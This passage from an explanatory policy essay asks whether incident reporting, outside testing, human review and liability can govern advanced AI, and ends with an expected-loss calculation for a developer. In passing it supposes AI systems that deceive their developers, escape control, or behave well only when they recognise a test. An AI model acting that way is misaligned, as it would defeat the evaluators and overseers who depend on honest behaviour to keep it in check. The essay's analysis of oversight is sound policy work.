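| Human review | The reviewer knows something the system doesn't | Only with new methods |
| Correction, appeal and compensation | Harm is limited and somebody can reverse or pay for it | Not for a catastrophe |

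Incident reporting carries over best, but its triggers would have to change. The American crash-reporting order requires a report only after a collision, which makes sense for cars because thousands of minor crashes reveal a defect before it kills many people. With a system that could do irreversible damage, a near miss may be the only warning. SB 53 falls short here because it generally requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk, but an escape that hurt nobody might not be reportable under either clause.

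Even 3,000 clean runs of a chatbot by outside testers are reassuring only if they resemble real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass them all and still be dangerous. Testers therefore need access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and one purpose of interpretability research is to help them understand those workings. They also need enough staff. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, warns that the public bodies meant to test frontier models in the United States, Britain and the EU are small and need results they can compare across laboratories. It argues that without that, a legal duty to test produces only the appearance of safety.

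Human review depends on the reviewer knowing something the system doesn't. The social workers in Colorado improved on a risk score because they had heard the latest report about the child. A superintelligent system would by definition know more than its reviewer about nearly everything, and she may not even be able to follow its argument. Safety researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight, and it was the main subject of 113 of the safety papers that Silva counted. One approach has AI systems check or criticise each other's work so that a person only has to judge a simpler question. Planted errors, which can test whether a benefits officer is paying attention, could also test these methods, but only for mistakes that people already know how to recognise.

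Appeal and compensation fail for a different reason. The cleaner who was refused a loan can win her appeal and get the money a month late, but an appeal can't undo a pandemic, and there may be no court left to hear it. Even for a disaster that most people survived, the threat of damages would be too weak to make a company careful. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million. If it were guided by liability alone, it would refuse to spend $100 million on a precaution that removed the risk.
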